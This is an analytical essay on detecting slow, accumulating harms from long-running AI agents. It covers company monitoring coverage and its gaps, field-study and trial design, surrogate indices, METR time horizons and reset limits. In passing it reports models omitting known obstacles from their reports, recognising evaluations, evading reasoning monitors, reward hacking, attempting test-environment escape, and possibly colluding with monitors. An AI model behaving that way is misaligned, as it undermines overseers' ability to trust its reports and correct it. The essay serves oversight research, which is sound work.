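The companies that build frontier models also use agents heavily, and in 2026 some published figures on how they monitor these agents. Most of this monitoring is offline, which means another model reads the transcript after the agent has acted.

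According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and reviews it about 30 minutes later. By then, the company may already have merged the agent's code.

Anthropic's coverage varied much more. From February to July 2026, according to the blog post, it ranged from 100% of one class of output from common agent harnesses to 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use and 0.02% of everything else. Filters then reduced the flagged material to about 50 trajectories a week for people to read. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It also admitted that its monitoring work had not covered evaluations, where it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now has a classifier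 that can block an attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs.

Google DeepMind has built a prototype that reviews its coding agents' work after it is done and passes the findings to people. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that it has analysed a million tasks, and that most flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent. They accept delayed review for low-risk actions that someone can reverse, and want real-time blocking for the most dangerous ones. A slow harm can fall between these two categories. For example, each wrong entry in a supplier record is easy to correct the same day, but after three months of payments and orders based on it, the damage may be hard to reverse.

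Low sampling rates are especially bad for detecting slow harm. A monitor that picks 0.2% of sessions at random will read about four of the library agent's 2,160 wake-ups. This works well for finding a fault present in every session. But if the harm becomes clear only when someone compares a particular session in week two with one in week ten, the chance that the monitor picks both is one in 250,000. An operator could read about the same number of sessions by choosing 0.2% of its agents at random and reading everything they do, which raises the chance of reading both sessions to one in 500.

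Sampling also slows sequential detection. If an operator checks only 50 of its 5,000 daily sessions (1%), a doubled incident rate takes about 100 days to detect instead of three.

The published figures also leave out how well the monitoring works from start to finish. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters keep 80% of those and reviewers act on 70% of the attacks they see, the company responds to only about half of them. GovAI wants companies to publish the figure for each stage, along with coverage and the time between an attack and its detection. Publishing the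 monitoring horizon would also be useful, because a company could score well on all of these measures with a monitor that never compares one session with another.

Outsiders have begun to check some of these systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The paper recommends running such assessments continuously and publishing a detailed report at least every quarter. For slow harms, these assessments would mainly help by checking the monitoring itself, which can weaken over months as staff remove rules or install a new model. Carlucci and colleagues also list the risk that the monitor and agent collude, since both are frontier models of a similar kind.

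### Cost, alerts and privacy

Reading the logs costs more than storing them. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's real-time classifiers for policy violations once added 23% to computing costs. The company reduced this to about 1% by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the first flagged. This works well for single bad requests, but a cheap check that covers only a short period will not flag slow harm, so the expensive check would never run on it.

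Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more closely than the rest. This makes sense for sudden failures, but the library agent would probably be in the lowest monitoring tier when it was installed. Its tier should depend on its current permissions and the age of its notes, and someone would have to review the tier about once a month.

Alerts can overwhelm the people who read them. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. With 5,000 sessions and five incidents a day, it produces about 54 alerts, of which four are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each takes nine hours. Tired reviewers may start to dismiss real problems. Reviewers at Anthropic dismissed some valid warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

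Alerts about a changed rate are much rarer than alerts about single sessions, so they add little to the number of alerts to review. But if a team tracks 100 quantities and each produces one false alarm every 1,000 days, the team will get a false alarm every ten days on average.

Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping everything for a long time. An agent's log may contain customers' names, medical details or trade secrets. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could identify its user even if the log omits the user's name. Some companies pay for an arrangement in which the developer keeps no data, but Anthropic's move to 30-day retention removes that option for its most capable models.

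Developers can do most of the monitoring described here with far less than full transcripts. Daily counts of sessions, incidents, open permissions and corrections, grouped by agent version and age, would be enough to detect a change in rate. The customer could keep the transcripts on its own servers and open them only when the counts suggest a problem. However, the developer could not look for harms that nobody had thought to count, and would rely on the customer to keep the right records.

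## Field studies that follow agents for months

Monitoring may show that a company's supplier records contain 93 errors after an agent has maintained them for 90 days, but not how many they would contain if the company's own staff had kept doing the work. The agent has done harm if that number is 20, and prevented harm if it is 150. A field study estimates the number by also following similar companies that don't use the agent.

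Without a comparison group, researchers can credit or blame an AI system for changes that would have happened anyway. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a seven-day experiment in which people who talked to a chatbot became less lonely, but so did the control group, possibly because people found the daily check-ins supportive. The chatbot's effect was only the difference between the two groups.

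### Three ways to make the comparison

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lot which teams get the agent. This removes the selection bias that arises because teams that choose an agent differ from those that don't. The bias can be large. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that early adopters of AI tools had already been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues. Even with random assignment, people may still behave differently because they know they have an agent, and teams that volunteer for a trial may differ from those that refuse.

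In a stepped-wedge trial, every team eventually gets the agent, and researchers randomly assign when each team starts. Teams may be more willing to join because none has to go without the agent permanently. But more teams are using the agent in later months, so the researchers have to separate its effect from anything else that changed over time, such as seasonal workload.

The stepped wedge also works poorly for slow harms unless the rollout is slow. If one group of teams starts using the agent each month for six months, the first group has used it for only five months when the last group starts. After that, every team has the agent, so researchers cannot directly compare teams with and without it to detect harm that takes six months to appear.

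Most existing studies are not randomised. They use difference-in-differences, which compares changes in two groups:

Effect = (change in companies with the agent) − (change in companies without it)

Suppose errors per 1,000 records rise from 10 to 16 in companies that install the agent and from 7 to 10 in the others. The estimated effect is 6 − 3, or three extra errors per 1,000 records. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the groups and any trend they share. It relies on both groups changing by the same amount if neither had installed the agent, an assumption called parallel trends. If companies install the agent because their bookkeeper has just resigned, their errors might have risen anyway. Researchers can check whether the groups' error rates moved together before adoption, but this won't reveal a change that began at the same time as adoption.

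The older versions of this method can also give wrong results when a harm grows over time. Suppose the agent adds one error a month at every company that installs it, and company A installs it in January and company B in April. From April, errors rise equally fast at both, so an analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will find no effect. Newer versions avoid this by using only companies that have not yet adopted the agent as comparisons.

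### What studies of coding tools found

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months, which a one-month study would have missed. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30% on average and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high.

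Most of the extra warnings appeared because the projects had more code, but complexity rose by about 9% even after the researchers accounted for this. In their model, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's speed gain, so the 9% rise probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. Many developers may have stopped using Cursor, which the researchers could not observe directly. The histories of 382 adopting projects are also ambiguous because their developers may have used other AI tools, although the results were somewhat stronger in projects with no sign of them.

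Cursor is mainly an assistant that a developer supervises. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, studied agents such as Codex and Devin, which can take on a whole task and submit the finished change for review. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI coding tools, code complexity, adjusted for the amount of code, was about 21% higher than expected in the month the agents arrived and about 49% higher five months later.

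In another 117 projects, which had already used AI assistants, the agents sped up work only briefly, but complexity still rose by an average of 43%. Complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before they adopted agents, so the agents probably did not cause all of the difference. Even so, this is some of the best field evidence that agents' effects can build up in the files they work on. It doesn't show whether the agents themselves changed, because the researchers measured the projects and not the agents' notes or memory.

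He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The developers mostly used Cursor and Claude Code, an agent that they directed themselves. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI. It reached about 1.5 times its pre-AI level after three months and twice its pre-AI level after nine.

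The size of this gain is uncertain. The researchers' main estimate, based on how much developers were using AI in April 2026, is a gain of 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

Over the same period, the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from about 39% to 21%. This fits the earlier account of people checking less, although the company had no comparison group for these figures. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, but that measure misses errors that nobody has noticed.

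### Trials with chatbot users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. Each condition paired text or one of two voice styles with a particular kind of conversation.

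On average, people became slightly less lonely but also spent less time with others. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, caused these changes. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot than lighter users, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But people chose how long to chat, and those who were becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the trial could not measure any that developed in that week.

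*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial in which the control group played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or relationships. The word-game control makes it easier to isolate the chatbot's effect, but three weeks may be too short to capture an attachment that takes months to form.

### When people won't work without AI

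A field study with a comparison group needs people who are willing to be in that group. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced developers listed their upcoming tasks and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, but METR (2026) reports that many people no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder too.

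With AI, developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks and new recruits took an estimated 4% less, but both 95% intervals included no effect. The real gain was probably larger, because developers held back the tasks they expected AI to speed up most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". The problem had begun earlier. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back important or daunting tasks.

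METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. That would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more might refuse to take part. For slow harms, researchers could instead give everyone an agent and wipe half the agents every night, as in the experiment suggested earlier. Nobody would have to work without AI, but the study would miss harm that the wiped agents also cause, including any decline in how carefully people check the agents' work.

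| Study | What people used | Comparison | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Speed at the Cost of Quality* | Mainly an assistant, with some agent features | Similar projects without Cursor | At least five months after adoption |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Autonomous coding agents | Similar projects without agents | Up to six months after adoption |
| He and colleagues | Assistants and agents directed by developers | Colleagues whose AI use had not changed | 28 months in total |
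| Fang and colleagues | A chatbot | Other versions of the chatbot | Four weeks |
| METR, second trial | Assistants and agents directed by developers | The same developers' tasks without AI | One task at a time |

Only Agarwal and colleagues focused on autonomous agents, and none of these studies followed individual agents as their notes and permissions built up.

### Harm that appears late

The follow-up period has to cover the time a harm takes to occur and the time someone takes to detect it. If a harm can take 90 days to occur and staff need another 60 to notice it, researchers need at least five months. They could avoid most of the 60-day wait by inspecting the records themselves. They should also choose the main measurement date in advance, because anyone who checks every month and reports the worst one is likely to find a difference by chance.

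Drop-out can hide a harm. Suppose 80 of 1,000 companies with the agent suffer a serious loss, compared with 50 of 1,000 without it. If half of the 80 abandon the agent and leave the study, the rate among the remaining companies is 40 in 960, or 4.2%, and the agent looks safer than no agent, where the rate is 5%. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports results only for people who completed all seven days. It is more reliable to keep following everyone and analyse them in their originally assigned group, even if they stopped using the agent.

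Model updates make it harder to identify what caused a change. He et al. tried to separate the effects of three model releases from the growing use of AI. As a check, they tested a fictitious release in August 2025, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Researchers could keep the agent's version fixed throughout a trial, but models are replaced so quickly that the result may be out of date by the end. If they have to update the agent, they can randomly choose which companies get the update first.

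Spillover occurs when the agent affects the comparison group. Two teams may share records, for example, or one reviewer may check both teams' work and become less careful with both. If the agent raises the rate of serious loss from 5% to 8%, but a fifth of that increase also reaches the comparison group, the difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.4. The study would then need about 60% more companies to detect it. Assigning whole organisations to one group or the other prevents much of this spillover.

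### When an early measure can replace a late one

Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by using surrogate outcomes, which are early measurements that predict a later one. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed combining several of them into a surrogate index. Researchers first use older data to learn how early measurements relate to the late outcome. They then apply that relationship to a new, shorter trial:

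Predicted effect = average of μ(S, X) with the agent − average of μ(S, X) without it

S stands for the early measurements and X for what researchers knew about each company beforehand. The index μ(S, X) is the average late outcome among earlier companies with the same S and X.

Suppose that, in older data, 15% of companies with more than 20 wrong supplier records after a month made a serious wrong payment within six months, compared with 4% of the others. In a new one-month trial, 30% of companies with the agent have more than 20 wrong records, compared with 10% of those without it. The predicted share of companies that make a serious wrong payment is then 7.3% with the agent and 5.1% without it, so the agent's predicted effect is an increase of 2.2 percentage points.

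*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three conditions for this to work. The first is that companies with and without the agent have no hidden differences once researchers account for X, which random assignment ensures. The second, surrogacy, is that once researchers know S and X, also knowing whether a company used the agent doesn't help them predict the late outcome. The third, comparability, is that S and X predict the late outcome in the same way in the old data and the new trial.

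Surrogacy fails if the agent can cause late harm without changing the early measurements. Suppose the agent switches off the software that catches duplicate payments. The early count of wrong records stays the same, so the predicted effect is too small. Researchers could add the state of that software to S, but only if they had thought to measure it.

A hidden common cause can produce the opposite error. Companies with careless bookkeepers may have more wrong records early on and more wrong payments later, so wrong records look more dangerous in the old data than they are. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this can make predicted effects too large. A change can even improve the early measure and worsen the late outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

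The method can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared predictions from a surrogate index with real revenue after 18 months and found that the estimated effects were indistinguishable once the index included more than the first month of data. But revenue is a favourable case because researchers can measure the same quantity early and late. When a backup is disabled, researchers have no early data loss to measure, even if data is eventually lost.

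People in industry also use the term more loosely. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the simplest version as estimating a late effect from the early effect on a measure, perhaps multiplied by a fixed factor. The coding studies show that such estimates could be badly wrong, since developers' early gain of 12% at one company grew to a doubling, while the much larger early gain in the Cursor projects disappeared.

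A good surrogate would weaken premise 4, because developers could then predict a slow harm from a short trial before release. But someone would have to complete a long study first, as they would for the quick tests that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its bookkeeping agent causes serious wrong payments within six months. The agent maintains supplier records for small companies, and each accounting firm in the study has 20 such companies as clients. Staff at a firm review the agent's work for all their clients, so the researchers assign whole firms to use the agent or not. After six months, auditors check every company's payments without knowing which companies had the agent.

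If p1 and p2 are the rates of harm without and with the agent, the number of companies needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × (p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))/(p1 − p2)²

The figure 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false positive in a two-sided test. If the rates are 5% and 8%, n is about 1,055.

Companies at the same firm tend to have similar results. With 20 companies per firm and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect described earlier is 1 + 19 × 0.02, or 1.38, which raises the number of companies needed per group to about 1,460. If 20% of the firms drop out, the researchers have to start with about 1,820 companies from 91 firms in each group, or 3,640 companies in total.

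This study would measure the agent's total effect, but not how much of it came from accumulated state. To measure that, the researchers could add a third group whose agents are reset to a clean state every night. If these agents caused harm at 6.5% of companies, detecting the difference from 8% would take about 4,700 companies per group, and more after allowing for drop-out and similarities between companies.

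Most field studies are also too small to detect rare harms. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 40,000 companies per group under the same assumptions about firms and drop-out. Surveillance across all customers is better suited to such harms, though it gives a less reliable comparison.

### Deciding when to stop

Partway through a study, the companies using the agent may seem to be making more wrong payments. Continuing could cost them money and hurt their suppliers, who never agreed to take part. If the researchers stop too soon, they may abandon a safe agent because of a chance result, or leave the evidence so weak that the developer releases a harmful one to far more companies.

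In medical trials, an independent committee often reviews the interim results so that the sponsor doesn't decide alone whether to stop the trial. The committee needs to agree on a stopping rule in advance, because repeated checks produce false alarms. If it checks the results five times and stops whenever the p-value is below 0.05, it has about a 14% chance of stopping a trial of an agent that makes no difference.

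A stricter stopping rule reduces false alarms but lets more harm continue. In the worked example, suppose firms join gradually and the committee checks when half of the six-month results are in. If the agent really raises the rate of harm from 5% to 8%, the committee has about a 50% chance of stopping the study at that point with a threshold of 0.05, but only about a 10% chance with a threshold of 0.001. A committee could reasonably require less evidence to stop for harm than to declare the agent safe.

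Six-month results may still come too late to protect many people. If all the firms join within three months, every firm assigned the agent will have used it for at least three months when the first results arrive. The committee therefore also needs early warnings, such as the number of wrong records after 30 days, and a rule for pausing the trial after a single very large loss. These warnings don't have to meet the strict conditions for a surrogate index, because the committee would use them to decide whether to investigate, not to estimate the final harm.

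Turning the agent off doesn't correct the records it has already changed. The researchers should set aside money for repairs before the trial starts and keep following the companies after the agent stops.

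## Whether tests can keep pace with longer autonomous work

By the time a six-month trial of a bookkeeping agent ends, customers may already be giving agents much longer jobs than those it tested. The best-known measure of this growth is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

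P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T50)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, P(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and T50 is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means that success falls more steeply as tasks get longer.

This works only if the agent fails some of the longest tasks, because otherwise the data put no upper limit on T50. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in early 2026, would take a person eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, and the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

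The results also depend on which tasks METR includes. Going from 170 tasks to 228 raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered one version of GPT-4's by 57%. The growth rate is more stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

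On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information for the main figures, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

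Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Which costs grow with the task

Doubling every 3.6 months amounts to growth of about tenfold a year. If the trend continued, agents that could complete one-week tasks would be able to complete ten-week tasks after a year and 100-week tasks after two. The trend may not continue. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets.

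The table shows how some of the costs would change, assuming that three people attempt each task at $150 an hour and that the agent works five times as fast as a person. METR reports only that agents are typically "several times faster" on the tasks they complete.

| | One-week task | Ten-week task |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time per attempt | 40 hours | 400 hours |
| Pay for three human attempts | $18,000 | $180,000 |
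| Agent's running time | 8 hours | 80 hours |
| Cost of one agent run, at $10 to $50 an hour | $80 to $400 | $800 to $4,000 |

Estimates of the agent's hourly cost are very rough. The Zero Energy runs cost about $11 an hour. The Russian-language *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026. It also reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. If the two figures describe similar researchers, that comes to about $53 an hour at list prices.

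Paying people is therefore by far the largest of these costs, and METR already avoids some of it by estimating how long people would take. It had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. But most tests for slow harm don't need human times at all. For example, a tester can check whether an agent disabled the backup without knowing how long a person would have taken to do the same job.

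Longer tasks are also harder for METR to build, because it wants each one to be a single coherent piece of work. It would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A tester looking for slow harm can string short jobs together, as long as the agent's notes and files carry over between them. The library agent's 2,160 wake-ups therefore make a good 90-day test, even though METR would count each as a ten-minute task.

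Testers still have to build a believable company for the agent to work in, and models can't yet do much of this work for them. In OpenAI's internal figures, agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training or evaluating models. That fits METR's experience with evaluations designed by AI.

As runs get longer, scoring may be the part of testing where the work grows fastest. METR's runs could in theory finish in about a day, but a whole evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. Some of that time is spent on restarts, and some on people checking for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. A run ten times as long takes about ten times as long to read. If reviewers also compare every session with every other one, they have 45 pairs to check for ten sessions and 4,950 for a hundred.

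Running time is less of a problem for now. An 80-hour run takes a little over three days, which fits easily into a three-week access period. After another tenfold increase it would take 33 days and no longer fit.

No task sets an upper limit on how long a persistent agent runs. Models from 2025 could do the library agent's checks, and a company could have left one running indefinitely. Slow harms can therefore occur without longer time horizons. Longer horizons matter because they give companies a reason to trust agents with bigger jobs and review them less often.

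### Success rates on real work

Benchmarks may overstate the length of tasks agents can handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for the tasks the company's researchers give to agents.

| Human time for the task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model that completes half of all week-long tasks should do much better than this on three-hour tasks. The success rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a separate test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

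In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from data like these that the well-known charts are badly misleading. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's chart are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam adds that this 80% horizon has grown far more slowly at OpenAI than forecasters expected.

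OpenAI's four percentages allow a rough check, using METR's curve and the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale. The 80% horizon is about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. Agents became much more likely to finish hard tasks, but not much more dependable on easy ones. The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far outside the range of the data. OpenAI's researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegated.

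Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to each task. METR expects that professionals who know the project would be faster. A task that takes METR's contractors a week might take an OpenAI researcher a day.

If the gap is real, testers have more time than METR's chart suggests. A horizon of 2.2 hours would have to double about four times to reach a 40-hour week, which would take about 15 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. The extra time helps with harms that require long, difficult projects, but does little about harms from the library agent, whose tasks are short. An unreliable agent may also leave more errors behind. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

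Agents' failures also keep people involved in the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures from earlier in 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention is a chance to notice other problems, but people will have fewer reasons to check the work as agents improve.

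### When the model changes before the study ends

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A 90-day study that began on the day of the first release would still have been running when the second came out. Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the time horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, two months after GPT-5.2 was released. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about threefold during a six-month study.

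A developer could reply that most findings carry over from one model version to the next. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives this some support. The new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially agentic ones.

The exceptions matter for slow harm, though. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, so an engineer who relied on those reports would learn of problems later. It showed more signs of recognising evaluations, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The system card also compares test results, and two versions could behave alike in short episodes but differ in week ten. Similarly, models that resisted pressure equally well from a clean start differed once they inherited a history of drift.

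Suppose 100 copies of the old version each worked for 90 days without doing harm. If the new version is effectively the same agent, the upper bound on its chance of harm over 90 days is about 3%. The bound rises to 6% if the developer counts each old run as half a run of the new version, and to 26% if each counts as a tenth. The old study doesn't show which weight is right. The weights also multiply with each replacement, so after three replacements at a half each, the original 100 runs count as 12.5 and the bound is 21%.

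Some findings from a long study should stay useful after the model is replaced, provided the study separately measures the model's error rate and how the company's staff oversee it. How quickly staff correct errors, whether anyone withdraws old permissions, and how soon reviewers stop reading carefully may change little when a new version arrives.

For the rest, the developer could start the new version from copies of the old agents' notes and files, as in the aged-state tests described earlier. This approach would miss problems that arise only from notes the new version itself writes over three months.

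### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can get more than three weeks of access if a company wants them there. For METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research pace, four researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and they interviewed staff.

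Anthropic reported in August that its models had not reached a threshold it had set, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours explains that Anthropic invited METR to examine that claim. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

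Faster progress, whatever its cause, makes the replacement problem worse. 80,000 Hours points out that each round of improvement leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. METR's estimate depended on how recent its data were. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and it rose to 1.9 when newer unreleased models were included.

Researchers could follow a group of internal agents for eleven weeks and record what happens to their notes, their permissions and the code they work on. Such a study may be feasible, because Anthropic already plans to give six METR staff "employee-like" access.

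Outsiders might not learn much from a study of slow harm inside an AI company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and took out most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. The company also still decides whether to grant access. A study of slow harm would draw on internal code and customers' records, which a company would have even more reason to withhold.

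### Limiting run length to what has been tested

The weekly resets suggested earlier for an agent still awaiting its long test could become a general rule. After a ten-day test, the developer would reset the agent every ten days, and would lengthen that interval as longer tests finish.

How much this helps depends on the hazard. For an agent that works for M hours in total and starts afresh every L hours, the Weibull formula becomes

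P = 1 − exp(−(M/L)(L/s)^k)

The table gives the chance of harm in a 720-hour month when s is 500 hours.

| How often the agent starts afresh | Rising hazard (k = 2) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 7% | 76% | 99.9% |
| Every ten days | 50% | 76% | 87% |
| Never | 87% | 76% | 70% |

If the hazard rises during a run, short limits on run length prevent most of the harm. If it stays constant, they make no difference. If it falls, they increase the harm, because each new run puts the agent back in its most dangerous hours. A developer therefore needs some evidence of how the hazard changes over a run before choosing a limit, and that evidence, again, has to come from runs of different lengths.

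The developer can raise the limit quickly. Suppose it starts 300 test copies on 1 March and releases the agent on 31 March. The oldest customer agent is always 30 days younger than the test copies. As long as the test copies do no harm, the developer can keep raising the limit, and no customer's agent has to stop. If a problem appears in the test copies on day 80, the developer has 30 days to respond before any customer's agent reaches that age.

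The head start has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. In Wu's personal assistant, the longest silent failure lasted 60 days. With a 30-day head start, customers would have been exposed to a similar failure for 30 days before the developer found it. A simulated calendar could put the test copies further ahead, if the simulation were good enough.

A head start delays release by a month, though, and a rival may release first. Customers may also get around the limit by copying the notes file into the fresh agent. A developer can't enforce any limit on a model that customers download and run themselves.

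Limiting how long an agent runs before a reset is least disruptive when the work comes in separate tasks. An agent working at five times human speed can finish a task that takes a person a working week in eight hours, so it could finish even with a daily reset. The library agent would lose more, because it would forget which versions it had already rejected and try them again. A reset at four o'clock would also interrupt the upgrade it began at three. Forgetting can be dangerous too, as it was for the agent that fell for an impersonator in a new channel.

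The most serious objection is that resetting the agent does not reset its surroundings. In the earlier example of supplier records, a fresh copy of the agent would read the same wrong prices every morning, and after 90 days there would still be about 93 errors. The permission from week two would remain open, and the reviewers would still approve changes without reading them. A company can restore an agent's notes to last month's version but not its own accounts, because it has paid suppliers and taken orders since then.

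Limits on the buildup of unchecked work and open permission exceptions would deal with this more directly than limits on time. The harness could stop the agent after 500 unchecked changes, or when a permission exception has been open for 30 days, until staff check a sample of the changes or renew the permission. These limits would still apply after a change of model, because the count would carry over with the files. They would slow the agent most at companies that check its work least, so those companies would have the strongest incentive to approve everything without checking it.
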